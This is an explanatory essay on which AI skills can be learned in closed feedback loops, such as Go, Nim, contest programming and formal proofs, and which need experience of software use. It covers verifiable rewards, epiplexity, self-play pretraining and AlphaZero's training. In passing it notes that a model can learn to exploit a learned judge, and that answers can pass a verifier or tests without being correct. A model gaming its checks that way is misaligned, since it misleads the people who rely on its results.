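# Which AI skills can be learned in closed feedback loops, and which need experience of the world: games, competitive programming, formal mathematics and software engineering

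## The question and the four kinds of work it compares

A computer program can learn some skills by practice alone. It makes an attempt, a second program scores it, and this repeats millions of times with no person involved. The board game Go is the standard example. Its rules settle which moves are legal, when a game is over and who won, so a program given only the rules can play both sides and get a correct result at the end of every game. Silver and Hassabis (2017) describe in *AlphaGo Zero* how a DeepMind program passed human level this way.

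A programmer changing a company's billing system is in a different position. Her manager might ask her, in a single line, to charge customers by the day when they switch plans mid-month. Her code runs and passes the existing tests. But the accountant at one large customer has relied for years on invoices rounding in a particular direction, and the finance team pastes the totals into a spreadsheet that breaks if a column moves. Nobody wrote either of these things down, so she learns about them by asking around or when the invoices go out.

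Go has a closed feedback loop, a training set-up in which a computer alone can run the task and judge the result, as often as anyone likes. The tests for the billing change provide part of such a loop, but they leave much of the work unchecked. Competitive programming and formal mathematics fall somewhere between the two. In competitive programming, contestants write short programs that solve puzzles under a time limit. In formal mathematics, people or machines write proofs in a language so exact that a computer can check every step. How far can a program get in games, competitive programming, formal mathematics and software engineering by practising in a closed loop, and what does it still need from people or the world?

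### Learning from a verdict

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a program improves by trial and error. The program chooses actions using a policy, which gives a probability to each possible action in any situation. A reward is a number the program receives after an action or a series of actions. Training shifts the policy toward the actions that tended to bring high reward. In Go, the situation is the board and an action is a move. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues used a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, given at the end of the game. Because a couple of hundred moves produce only one such number, it takes a great many games to separate the good moves from the bad ones made in the same games.

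A language model is a program that predicts the next word in a sequence. Its first training stage is pretraining, which *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (2026) describes as predicting next or missing words across billions or trillions of examples, mostly from the internet. People wrote most of that material, which includes a great deal of code and mathematics. In reinforcement learning terms, the text so far is the situation and the next word is the action. The language model is therefore already a policy, and developers can train it further with rewards.

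The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes two main ways to assign rewards. Developers can reward outputs that people prefer, or outputs that are correct on tasks such as mathematics and code. The second method needs a verifier, a procedure that judges an answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the usual verifiers: win or loss for games, a run of tests for code, and for mathematics either a program that compares formulas or a proof checker such as Lean, which accepts a proof only if every step follows by its rules.

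*Tulu 3* (2024), a paper on training openly available language models, gave this method the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The procedure is short. The developers give the model a task *x*. The model writes an answer *y*. The verifier *v* pays a fixed amount α if the answer is correct and nothing otherwise (the Tulu team set α to 10 after some pilot runs). Training then adjusts the policy π to make the following quantity as large as possible, on average over many tasks and answers:

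$$v(x,y) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left[\pi(y|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\right]$$

The second term penalises the model for drifting from a reference model, π_ref. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and β sets how strong the penalty is. In most such set-ups, the reference is the model as it was when this stage began.

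The brake matters for the question of what a program takes from people. The reference model got its habits from pretraining and from later tuning on examples and preferences, so the training objective rewards the new model for staying close to something that human text had shaped. People also supplied the tasks. Of the roughly 30,000 in *Tulu 3*, half came from two collections of mathematics problems with known answers, and the other half were instructions with constraints that a program can check. For the mathematics problems, the verifier compared only the final answer with the known one, so a muddled argument that reached the right answer earned the full reward.

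Language models also need the human starting point for a practical reason. Two Go programs that play at random still finish the game, and one of them wins, so they can learn from the first result. A language model with random settings would produce gibberish, which never passes a test or proves a theorem. Every attempt would earn zero, and a policy can't improve when all its attempts score the same. Pretraining gets the model to the point where some attempts succeed. This is one reason developers add verifiable rewards late. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) places them in the last of the three stages of the Tulu recipe, and describes that small run as a precursor of modern reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1.

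According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, a mechanical verifier removes the errors of a learned judge, which is usually a second model that imitates human preferences and that the first model can learn to exploit. The one failure left, on this account, is an answer that passes the check without being correct. That is fair, but the size of this failure varies enormously, from Go, where it hardly exists, to the billing system, where it is most of the problem.

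### Rules, human records and live experience

A program can learn from three sources. In rules-only learning, it uses the rules and the judge's verdicts, without human examples. It can also train on human records, which are the games, text, code, problems and proofs that people made. The third source is live experience, the observations a program gets by interacting with people, systems in operation or physical things. A program can combine these sources, and different programs can learn the same skill from different ones. Earlier versions of AlphaGo first trained on thousands of games by human amateurs and professionals, as Silver and Hassabis recount, and AlphaGo Zero skipped that step.

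"Does it need real-world experience?" can therefore mean whether the program needs human records in training or whether it needs live contact with the world, and the two questions can have different answers.

Go needs neither human records nor live contact with the world. A program that proves theorems may need plenty of records but no live contact. According to *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025), DeepMind's AlphaProof started from around a hundred thousand formal proofs that mathematicians had written over many years, then practised against a proof checker. A robot arm can need live contact but no human records. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018), the roboticist Chelsea Finn said that simulators of the time missed the details of touching surfaces, so a task like screwing on a bottle cap took real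 practice. The billing change plausibly needs both, because human records cover what an invoice is and how tax rounding usually works, but somebody still has to learn what this particular accountant expects.

Silver and Sutton use "experience" for any data that a program generates by interacting with its environment, including AlphaProof's practice with the proof checker. In the narrower sense of live experience, that practice belongs to a closed loop, because the checker's replies come from a computer and would be the same in any year and any country. In software engineering, a program that tests a copy of the billing code on a sealed-off machine, which engineers can reset at will, is also in a closed loop, but the same program gains live experience when it works on the system that sends invoices to real customers, even if the billing code is identical.

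Records and live experience also overlap. A bug report records a problem somebody had with a running system, so a language model trained on a million bug reports has, in a sense, a good deal of second-hand contact with running systems. This makes it hard to assess claims that such a model "has no experience of the world". Second-hand contact helps most with problems that occur in the same way in many places, because somebody has probably written them down, and much less with the habits of one finance team.

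### The four compared

The comparison also depends on the specification, a statement of what a program or proof is supposed to achieve. The specification is sometimes complete before the work begins, but in other cases people discover parts of it only when they are unhappy with a finished program.

| Kind of work | Are the rules complete? | Who sets the tasks? | What judges the answer? | How soon does the verdict come? | What does a pass fail to show? |
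|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | Yes, given a scoring rule that covers every final position | Nobody; play itself produces the positions | The scoring rule | At the end of the game, within minutes at machine speed | That every move was good, or that the same play beats other opponents |
| Competitive programming | Nearly; the problem statement fixes inputs, outputs and limits on time and memory | Contest authors | A run on hidden tests | Usually within seconds or minutes | That the program is right on inputs outside the tests |
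| Formal mathematics | Yes for what counts as a proof; no for what is worth proving | Mostly mathematicians, who also put the questions into formal language | A proof checker | Usually within seconds or minutes | That the formal statement means what its author intended, or that the result matters |
| Software engineering | No; part of the specification lies in users' habits and expectations | Users, customers and managers | Tests, then human reviewers, then use | Often minutes for tests; weeks or months for use | That people wanted this change, or that it will hold up in use and under later changes |

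Even in Go, engineers had to build part of the closed feedback loop, though this took little work and they had to do it only once. Human players stop when both can see who owns what, and their scoring rules are not well defined if a game ends before the borders are settled. Programs that play at random end games in that unsettled state. Silver and colleagues therefore trained AlphaGo Zero with Tromp–Taylor scoring instead, and kept the Chinese rules for tournament and evaluation games. They also capped a game at 722 moves. At roughly 0.4 seconds a move in training, the longest possible game lasts just under five minutes.

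Contest judges have a different weakness, which is that they test a program on only a sample of the inputs it could receive. If a problem asks for the shortest route between two towns, and the problem setters forget to include a map with no route between them, a program that crashes on such a map can still pass. Careful setters think of this case and many trickier ones, but for most problems they can't list every input.

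When a proof checker accepts a proof that a statement holds for all whole numbers, the proof covers every case, not just a sample. But the statement itself may not mean what its author intended. In Lean, for instance, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0, and someone who forgets this can write a theorem that looks right but means something else. The checker will accept a correct proof of that theorem, and it can't test whether the intended theorem matters to anyone.

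In software engineering, the delay before a verdict is as much a problem as who gives it. The billing programmer's tests finish within minutes, but the first real evidence of whether the program works for the accountant arrives with the next monthly invoice. A training method that needs millions of verdicts is impractical if each one takes a month, so developers who want a closed loop have to train on the tests and hope that they are a good proxy for everything else that matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" for AI systems in general, in which results in tests before release often seem to overstate practical usefulness because the tests leave out some of the complexity of real tasks.

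A figure from 1977 suggests that much of software work has this character. Lehman (1980), in *Programs, Life Cycles, and Laws of Software Evolution*, put maintenance at about 70 percent of American spending on programs that year, and development at about 30 percent. The figure doesn't directly measure today's budgets, but maintenance means changing programs that people already use, and people form unwritten expectations of the programs they use.

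Lehman also sorted programs by their relation to the world, and Expressions of Change's *Lehman's SPE-classfication* (2017) summarises the scheme. A formal specification fully defines what an S-type program does. For a P-type program, people can state the problem precisely, but any solution has to approximate the real world. An E-type program automates a human activity and becomes part of the world it serves. The billing system is E-type, but it contains a small function that counts the days between two dates, which is about as S-type as anything in a programming contest.

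So the four kinds of work don't divide neatly into Go, contests and proofs on one side and software on the other, because parts of software engineering belong on each side. Formal mathematics resembles Go in how reliably results can be judged, but it is much closer to software in depending on people to decide what is worth doing.

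## What can be computed from rules and what has to be observed

The rules of Go fit on a page, and AlphaGo Zero's training procedure is also short. Together they produced a large neural network that played above human level, although nobody had shown it an opening or explained which shapes are weak. Where did its knowledge of Go come from?

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, ask this about AlphaZero, a later program that learned chess and shogi as well as Go in the same way. They point out that the standard theories of information give an odd answer, which is that the training added almost nothing. One of these theories uses Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity *K* of a string of bits *x* is the length of the shortest program that prints *x* and then stops:

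$$K(x)=\min\{|p| : U(p)=x\}$$

Here *p* is a program, |*p*| is its length in bits, and *U* is a fixed computer that can run any program. The first million digits of π have a low Kolmogorov complexity because a short program can compute them all. A trained Go network also has a low complexity, because it can be computed by a short program containing the rules of Go, the training procedure and the starting value of the random-number generator. Even if the network fills many megabytes, its complexity can't exceed the length of that program by more than a small constant.

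But *K* ignores running time, so a program that occupies a data centre for a month counts the same as one that finishes in a second. The rules of Go in principle determine who wins from every position, but only a player with unlimited time could work this out by following every line of play to the end. Training gives the network knowledge by doing a small, well-chosen part of this computation in advance and storing the results, so the network can judge a position in a fraction of a second. Finzi and colleagues mention an older measure that does count computation, Charles Bennett's "logical depth" of 1988, which is roughly the number of steps a nearly shortest program needs to produce its output.

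### Three piles of counters and a port number

Nim is small enough to show the whole process. Two players take turns, each time removing one or more counters from any one pile. Whoever takes the last counter wins. If the piles start with 3, 4 and 5 counters, only 4 × 5 × 6 = 120 positions can arise, so a computer can work backwards from the empty table and label each one as won or lost.

There is also a shortcut, known since 1901. Write the piles in binary and take their exclusive-or, which means putting a 1 under each column that holds an odd number of 1s and a 0 under the others:

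| Pile | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Exclusive-or | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A player wins by always leaving zeros in the bottom row. The opponent then has to change exactly one pile, which makes at least one column odd, and from any such position some move restores the zeros. The empty table has all zeros, so the player who keeps restoring them takes the last counter. Here the twos column is odd. Flipping that digit in the pile of 3 gives 1, so she should take two counters from it. Flipping it in the other piles would turn 4 into 6 or 5 into 7, and the rules don't allow adding counters. Taking two from the pile of 3 is therefore the only winning move, and it can be computed from the rules without any recorded games.

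That doesn't guarantee that a program will learn it by practice. In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) trained an AlphaZero-style program on Nim. It did well on very small boards, but its learning got much worse as they added piles. It never became proficient with ten or more, although they argue that such a method should be expected to handle over fifty. On the larger boards, its network did no better than guessing at suggesting moves or judging who was winning. Zhou and Riis blame the odd-or-even test. Covering a single pile in Nim can leave no clue to who is ahead, whereas a Go board with one corner covered still gives a fair idea. A partly correct understanding of Nim therefore doesn't help the program, which leaves self-play little to build on, and the program's early mistakes become wrong labels in its training data.

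Some facts can't be calculated and have to be observed. Suppose an administrator chooses the port on which a server accepts network connections uniformly at random from the 65,536 possible numbers. Predictions are usually scored by their loss, which is log₂(1/*p*) bits when a model gave probability *p* to what actually happened. Without observing the choice, the best possible model gives every port a probability of 1/65,536 and has a loss of 16 bits, because 2¹⁶ = 65,536. More computation can't reduce this loss, but reading the server's configuration file brings it to zero because the file states the port number.

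Administrators seldom choose port numbers uniformly at random, so human records help predict them. The database system PostgreSQL uses port 5432 unless somebody changes it, and a language model trained on thousands of configuration files will give that number a high probability. If that probability is one half, encoding the port takes one bit instead of 16 whenever the port is 5432. But the model can't learn from those files which port a server uses if its administrator changed it last week, or what rounding one customer's accountant expects on her invoices. A program with access only to a Python interpreter could learn a great deal about Python by running code, but it could never find out that server's port.

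### Measuring structure for a learner with limited time

Epiplexity, the measure that Finzi and colleagues propose, separates these cases. Take some data *X* and a time limit *T*. Among all the prediction programs *P* that run within the limit, find the one that makes this sum smallest:

$$|P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{P(X)}\right]$$

The first term is the program's length in bits, and the second is its average loss on the data (𝔼 stands for the average). The program with the smallest total is called *P*\*, so a longer program is chosen only if it reduces the loss by more than it adds in length. The length of *P*\* is the epiplexity of the data, the structure that a learner with this much time can find and store. Its remaining loss is the time-bounded entropy, the part that still looks random to that learner.

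For port numbers drawn uniformly at random, the best predictor is a line or two of code that gives every port the same probability, so epiplexity is close to zero and entropy is 16 bits per port. For winning moves in Nim, the exclusive-or formula is short and fast, so both quantities are small. Nobody knows a similar shortcut for Go. The best predictor that can run with the available computing power is probably large, which would explain why a game with only a few rules leads to a network that takes up megabytes.

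Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity from neural networks. Their simplest estimate is the area between a network's loss curve, which plots its loss during training, and the curve's final level. If the loss keeps falling for a long time, the network is learning a lot. A model that already treats all ports as equally likely has a flat curve at 16 bits, so the area is zero. They call this estimate a heuristic. Their more rigorous method usually gives values several times smaller, but the two tend to agree on which data contain more structure.

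One test of the idea used cellular automata, which are rows of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1. At every step, a cell takes a new value that depends only on itself and its two neighbours, so eight bits specify a complete rule. Networks were trained to predict what a row of 64 cells would look like after 48 steps. They soon predicted rule 15 almost perfectly and made no progress with rule 30. Under rule 54 the loss fell slowly and kept falling, because the row fills with moving patterns that collide in regular ways, and a network can learn those patterns one after another. All three rules are equally short, but only rule 54 produced much epiplexity.

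Rule 30's final row looked random to networks that had to give it directly, but it isn't random in any absolute sense, because an ordinary computer can carry out the 48 steps almost instantly. The output of a good random-number generator is similar. It follows from a short secret seed, yet Finzi and colleagues prove, under the usual assumptions of cryptography, that it looks almost perfectly random to any efficient program without the seed. If the administrator got the port from such a generator, the number would be computable in principle, but looking it up would still be the only sensible way to get it.

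A second experiment with rule 54 supports the idea that a network stores results it lacks the computing power to work out again. In this experiment, some networks could write out the intermediate rows before giving the last one. With little computing power, networks did better by predicting the final row directly, and the epiplexity of this approach rose as computing power increased and the networks picked up more patterns. Above a certain level of computing power, the step-by-step networks suddenly did better and epiplexity dropped sharply, probably because they had found the rule and could apply it 48 times. A Go player with enough time to compute would likewise need only the rules.

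### Self-play with no human data

If computation can create knowledge of Go, it might also create some of what language models normally get from human text. Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues tested this in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (September 2026). They distinguish two things a model can learn from data. Contingent information, such as the port number, consists of the facts and symbols of one particular world, and a program can get it only by observing that world or reading somebody's record of it. Universal structure consists of patterns found in many kinds of data, such as copying, recursion and parts nested inside other parts. The expectation that a sequence will repeat is also universal, or close to it.

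The experiment uses two neural networks of the type behind most language models, both starting from random settings. One, the generator, writes short computer programs. The other, the learner, practises predicting what those programs print, one byte (a number from 0 to 255) at a time. The training uses no text, images or sound made by people.

The programs are in a version of Brainf\*ck, a deliberately tiny programming language. Its eight instructions move along a row of memory cells, add or subtract one, start and end loops, and read and write bytes. In principle, they are enough to compute anything that any computer can. For example, `+[.++]` adds one to a cell, then repeatedly prints the cell and adds two, which gives 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on. Cowsik and colleagues made sure that every string of instructions runs. A bracket without a partner does nothing, and a step off one end of the memory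 leads to the other end. Even gibberish, which would never pass a test or a proof checker, therefore gives the learner something to practise on.

Each round has the same steps:

1. The generator writes a batch of new programs. The system adds some slightly altered copies of earlier successes and some old programs.
2. A computer runs them all. Programs can read random bytes, so the same program may print different things on different runs.
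3. The learner takes one training step on the printed bytes.
4. The generator receives a reward for each program, and training makes highly rewarded programs more likely.

The reward was the hard part. Cowsik and colleagues first considered rewarding output that the learner found difficult. A generator can exploit that by printing random bytes, which are as difficult as anything can be and teach nothing. Instead, they compare what a program would teach with what the learner has been learning lately:

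$$r_i = \left|\left\langle \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(y_i;\theta_e),\; P_e \odot (\theta_{\lfloor e/2\rfloor}-\theta_e)\right\rangle\right|$$

In this formula, *y*ᵢ is the output of program *i*, ℒ is the learner's loss on that output, and θₑ is the learner's settings in the current round *e*. The gradient ∇ gives the direction in which changing the settings would change the loss fastest. The difference on the right is the change in the settings since the halfway point of the training so far. *P*ₑ rescales each setting as the learner's own training method does (⊙ means multiplying entry by entry), and the angle brackets measure how well the two directions line up. A program earns a high reward if training on its output would still change the settings a lot in the direction they have recently been moving. Output the learner has mastered earns little because its gradient is near zero, and noise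 earns little because its gradients point in random directions.

The formula takes an absolute value, so a program that pushes the learner backwards earns as much as one that pushes it forwards. This fits poorly with the idea of rewarding progress. Cowsik and colleagues chose the formula after trying several at small scale. It did better than the signed version on most of their test sets, but not on web text or C code.

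Learners with a million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) had a loss of 5.34 bits per byte on web text. Guessing evenly among all 256 bytes gives a loss of 8. When the researchers shuffled the rewards among the programs, the loss was 5.96, and when they replaced the generator with random instructions, it was 7.75. Rewarding the generator for the opposite of the formula gave 10.62, worse than guessing. They also tested the learners on random bytes, which, like the port number, have no pattern to find, and no version got below 8.02.

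### Comparisons with random programs and with grammars

To test whether any large supply of programs would do, Cowsik and colleagues trained models on programs made by picking instructions at random until an end marker came up. These models improved far more slowly as computing power grew than those trained with self-play, even though random picking can reach every program that self-play can and favours short ones. The researchers looked for five kinds of number sequence, and among 164 million random programs they found only sequences with constant steps, such as 1, 3, 5, 7. By round 512, self-play had also produced Fibonacci, geometric, quadratic and cubic sequences. At the same number of programs per round, random picking would be expected to take more than 53,000 rounds to produce any one of those four kinds.

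Random grammars were a stronger baseline. A grammar here is a small set of rules for replacing symbols with strings of other symbols, and it produces nested, repetitive text that looks a little like language or code. Models trained on this text beat the self-play models on real text and code, but did worse on images, melodies, speech and other audio. So for language, a good human guess about its general form helped more than this search through all programs. Only the self-play models improved on all six tasks that models had to learn from examples in their input, such as adding two numbers or reversing a string. The grammar models did well at looking up pairs and poorly at most of the rest.

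The headline result concerns scaling. On each kind of natural data, the loss fell with computing power *C* roughly as *E* + *AC*⁻ᵇ, where *E* is a floor, *A* is a constant and the exponent *b* sets the pace. Cowsik and colleagues compare their exponents with published ones for models that trained directly on such data:

| Test data | *b* for self-play, no natural data | *b* for training on natural data |
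|---|---|---|
| Web text | 0.123 | 0.048–0.099 |
| Small colour photographs | 0.145 | 0.065–0.10 |
| Audio, 8-bit | 0.260 | 0.12–0.14 |
| Formal proofs (Metamath) | 0.129 | 0.17 |
| C source code | 0.116 | 0.17 |
| Human DNA | 0.435 | 0.01–0.06 |

An exponent of 0.123 means that ten times the computing power removes about a quarter of the loss above the floor. A model can get steadily better at predicting photographs without being trained on any. But the exponent describes only how fast the loss approaches its floor, and the floor can be high. A self-play model can have a better exponent on web text than an ordinary language model and still predict web text far worse.

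### Separating the two kinds of information

To explain these curves, Cowsik and colleagues extend a well-known formula for the loss of a language model:

$$L = E + A\,N^{-\alpha} + B\,D_c^{-\beta} + C\,D_u^{-\gamma}$$

*L* is the loss, and *E* is the part of it that no model can remove. *N* is the number of parameters, and *D_c* and *D_u* are the effective amounts of contingent information and universal structure that the model has received. *A*, *B* and *C* (no longer computing power) set the size of each shortfall, and α, β and γ set how quickly it shrinks as the model gets more parameters, contingent information or universal structure. The older formula had one term for data, and this one has two.

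In self-play, *D_c* never grows, so its term stays constant and raises the floor on the loss. If the supply of universal structure grows as a power of the amount of self-play, the loss above that floor also falls as a power of it, as it does in the curves. In ordinary training both supplies grow together, and in the long run the slower of the two improvements determines how fast the loss falls. Self-play can improve a model only through universal structure, yet its exponents are similar to those of ordinary training. Cowsik and colleagues therefore cautiously suggest that universal structure accounts for an important part of what models gain from more natural data.

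That is an interpretation, and the experiment tests it only weakly. Nobody measured *D_c* or *D_u* separately. The power-law growth of *D_u* is an assumption, and the curves would look the same if some other process improved at that rate. Similar exponents could also be a coincidence, and for DNA they aren't similar at all. The formula also gives an infinite loss when *D_c* is zero, so it can only be a rough guide. The distinction itself is sounder than the formula, because a model can't infer a particular world's port numbers without data from that world.

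"Zero data" is also not strictly accurate, because the researchers chose learning rates, batch sizes and two other training settings by checking the loss on web text and DNA, though they never trained the networks on this natural data. All the models had fewer than 25 million parameters, far fewer than current language models, and the results may not hold at larger sizes.

In a follow-up test, Cowsik and colleagues examined whether self-play still helps once natural data is available. They trained two identical models with 24.4 million parameters on real data, one starting from self-play and the other from random settings. On sound recordings, the self-play model finished learning after 320 million bytes and the other after 496 million. On photographs, they finished after 421 million and 588 million. By the end, their losses were much closer together. The researchers left the self-play training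 out of the comparison on the grounds that one self-play model can serve as the starting point for many others.

### Letting a language model write the training program

*PRECOCIAL* (Gu, Payani and Ellis, October 2026) describes a more practical way to look for useful artificial data. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4, writes a Python program that generates strings of abstract symbols. A small network trains on the strings, and a copy of it then trains on a real dataset, such as encyclopedia articles. The system keeps the program only if the copy predicts held-out data from that dataset at least as well as the best result so far. The language model then uses the scores to rewrite the program, and the process runs for ten rounds.

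Gu and colleagues say their search differs from self-play pretraining in two ways. It targets a particular task, and it produces one readable program, whereas the self-play system's method for generating data remains inside the generator network. The two approaches also differ in what comes from people. Claude learned from human text, the list of rule types in its instructions comes from earlier research, and the search uses real data to select programs. The method therefore uses human records throughout, although the strings it generates contain no facts and a check rejects any program that uses English words.

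Networks trained first on artificial data from the final programs, and then for 10,000 steps on encyclopedia articles, reached a perplexity of 5.28. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options that would leave a model as uncertain as it is, so lower is better.) Networks given the same amount of artificial training from a collection of handwritten rules reached 5.47, and networks without any artificial training reached 5.60. On one of the two sets of Python code, the artificial training made no difference.

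The best evidence that general structure produces the improvement comes from transfer, where training on one kind of task improves performance on another. Programs that the system had tuned for two puzzles, stacking blocks and pushing boxes, were as good at preparing networks for text and code as programs tuned for text and code. Gu and colleagues also repeated the block-stacking search while showing Claude only its programs and their scores, not the task. None of the 298 rules it added had anything to do with planning, yet the resulting networks solved 19.6 percent of the test problems, compared with 21.6 percent when Claude could see the task. With only nine runs per condition and results that varied widely between runs, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

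The networks in this study are smaller still, at 0.15 to 3.36 million parameters, and the benefit mostly comes early in training. Across the four text and code datasets, the perplexity of networks with no preparation was 1.69 higher than that of prepared networks after 2,000 steps on real data, and 0.31 higher after 20,000. Real text also contains plenty of general structure, so a network trained on enough of it can learn the structure and the facts together.

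## Learning board games from the rules alone

A program learning chess or Go doesn't have to look up outside facts, such as a server's port number, but it needs a way to improve from its own poor games. It also has to cope with opponents it has never met, whose habits the rules don't describe.

### One training cycle

AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero train in almost the same way. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe the AlphaZero version. A single neural network with settings θ takes a board position *s* and produces two outputs:

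$$(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$$

Here **p** is a list of probabilities, one for each possible move, and *v* is the predicted result for the player whose turn it is, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The settings start out random, so both outputs are useless at first.

The program doesn't simply play the move with the highest probability. It first runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations in hundreds of short simulations:

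1. From the current position, the program follows moves down the tree until it reaches a position it hasn't examined yet.
2. The network evaluates that position. If the game is over there, the program uses the true result under the rules instead.
3. The program carries this value back up the path. For each move on the path, it updates a count of how often the search has tried the move and the average value of the positions it led to. The sign flips at each level, because a good position for one player is a bad one for the other.

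In step 1 the program has to choose which move to follow. Eric Jang, a robotics researcher who rebuilt AlphaGo in 2026, goes through the usual formula in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Building AlphaGo from scratch*:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a\left[Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}\right]$$

*Q*(*s*,*a*) is the average value of move *a* so far, and *P*(*s*,*a*) is the probability the network gave it. *N*(*s*) is the number of visits to the position, *N*(*s*,*a*) is the number of those visits in which the search tried move *a*, and *c* is a constant. The first term favours moves that have turned out well. The second favours moves to which the network gave a high probability, and it shrinks as the search tries a move more often.

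Take a made-up position with three legal moves, after 16 visits and with *c* set to 1:

| Move | Network's probability | Visits | Average value | Second term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 12 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| B | 0.30 | 3 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.10 | 1 | −0.20 | 0.20 | 0.00 |

The network gave A a higher probability than B, but the next simulation goes to B. If the average values stayed the same, B would get about 1,480 of the first 1,600 visits, A about 115 and C fewer than ten. The moves' shares of the visits form a new list of probabilities, called **π**. In training, the program picks its move at random according to these probabilities, so that its games vary. It also adds noise to the network's probabilities at the top of the tree, so that the search sometimes tries moves to which the network gave a low probability.

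The program plays both sides like this until the game ends, and the rules supply the result *z*, which is +1, 0 or −1. Every position from the game then becomes a training example. Training adjusts the network to reduce this loss:

$$l = (z-v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log\mathbf{p} + c\|\theta\|^2$$

The first term compares the predicted result with the real one. If the network predicted 0.2 and the player went on to win, this term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The second term compares the network's move probabilities with those from the search. In the example it is about 1.16, and it would fall to about 0.28 if the two sets of probabilities matched exactly. The last term penalizes large settings (this *c* is a different constant). The program then plays more games with the adjusted network, and the cycle repeats.

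In AlphaGo Zero, a new network had to beat the best network so far in at least 55 percent of games before it could produce training games. AlphaZero drops this test and always uses its latest network to produce them.

Learning can start because the rules score finished positions correctly, however bad the network is. Near the end of a game, simulations reach finished positions, and the network learns from the results to evaluate late positions. Searches from slightly earlier positions then reach positions that the network evaluates well, so its evaluations gradually become reliable further back toward the opening.

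### A better target at every move

The search in the example turned probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 into roughly 0.07, 0.92 and 0.00. Training teaches the network to produce the second set of probabilities without searching. The next search therefore starts with better guesses, looks further ahead along sensible lines of play and produces even better probabilities. In a game of 300 moves, the program gets 300 such corrections, for the loser's moves as well as the winner's.

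Search can make play worse if the network's evaluations are bad enough, as probably happened on the large Nim boards. It usually helps in Go, chess and shogi. Silver and colleagues suggest this is partly because AlphaZero averages many evaluations, so their errors tend to cancel out. Traditional chess programs look for the best line against best play, so one badly mistaken evaluation can decide the move.

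A language model that earns a reward only for its final answer gets much less from each attempt. Suppose it writes an answer *y* to a question *x*, made of *T* tokens (the words and word fragments that it produces one at a time). In its simplest form, the direction in which training changes the model is

$$\hat g = R(y)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

where *R*(*y*) is the reward for the whole answer. As Jang (2026), in *AlphaGo Podcast Errata*, points out, the same number multiplies every token. If a proof contains one brilliant step and forty pointless ones and reaches the right answer, training makes all of them more likely. Developers usually subtract the score they would have expected, which helps, but the adjusted score still applies to the entire answer. Separate rewards for each part would reduce the noise, and Jang says that nobody has a good way of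 scoring individual tokens.

The brilliant step will turn up more often in successes than in failures, so training can still find it given many attempts. The introduction to the Dwarkesh Podcast interview mentions answers of more than 100,000 tokens.

Jang tried something similar in Go. He kept the tree search for choosing moves, but trained the network to copy the moves from games it won, not the search results. The network stopped improving when it was about even with KataGo, a strong open-source program. In a hypothetical example from the Dwarkesh Podcast, two equally strong players play 100 games of 300 moves each, and a real improvement in play decides only one game. The other wins are luck. Copying the winners is inefficient because only one of the 30,000 moves is worth learning, and the results don't show which one.

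DeepSeek R1's developers tried adding tree search to a language model, and Dwarkesh Podcast lists the two obstacles they reported. A Go player has at most 361 points to choose from, but the number of ways to continue a half-finished argument is practically unlimited. It is also much harder to predict whether half an argument will lead to a correct answer than to judge who is ahead on a Go board. These are problems with current methods and may be solved. For now, a program can learn far more from each result in one closed loop than in another, even if both loops check results equally reliably.

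### Games, hours and results

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in about three days, according to lecture slides from Rose-Hulman (2024). It used 1,600 simulations per move. It then won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had started by learning from human games and had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Silver and Hassabis report that after 40 days it was also stronger than AlphaGo Master, which had beaten the world's top-ranked player, Ke Jie.

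The programs also differed in other ways, so that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of human game records. The older AlphaGo used two networks, some hand-designed inputs and fast random playouts. The AlphaGo Zero paper describes a better comparison, in which the researchers trained a network of the same design on games by human experts. That network was stronger at first and remained better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-play program overtook it in playing strength within a day and ended up stronger.

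AlphaZero used half as many simulations per move, and a separate network for each game:

| | Chess | Shogi | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play games | 44 million | 24 million | 21 million |
| Training time | 9 hours | 12 hours | 34 hours |
| Overtook | Stockfish after 4 hours | Elmo in under 2 hours | AlphaGo Lee after 8 hours |
| Opponent in final match | Stockfish | Elmo | AlphaGo Zero after 3 days |
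| Result over 100 games | 28 wins, 72 draws | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses | 60 wins, 40 losses |

Stockfish and Elmo were champion programs for chess and shogi, and people had refined their methods of evaluating positions over many years. AlphaZero beat both, and in chess it examined 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. Chess programmers objected that Stockfish had a fixed minute per move and only one gigabyte of memory for positions it had already analysed. That is a fair complaint about the margin, but memory settings are unlikely to explain 28 wins without a loss.

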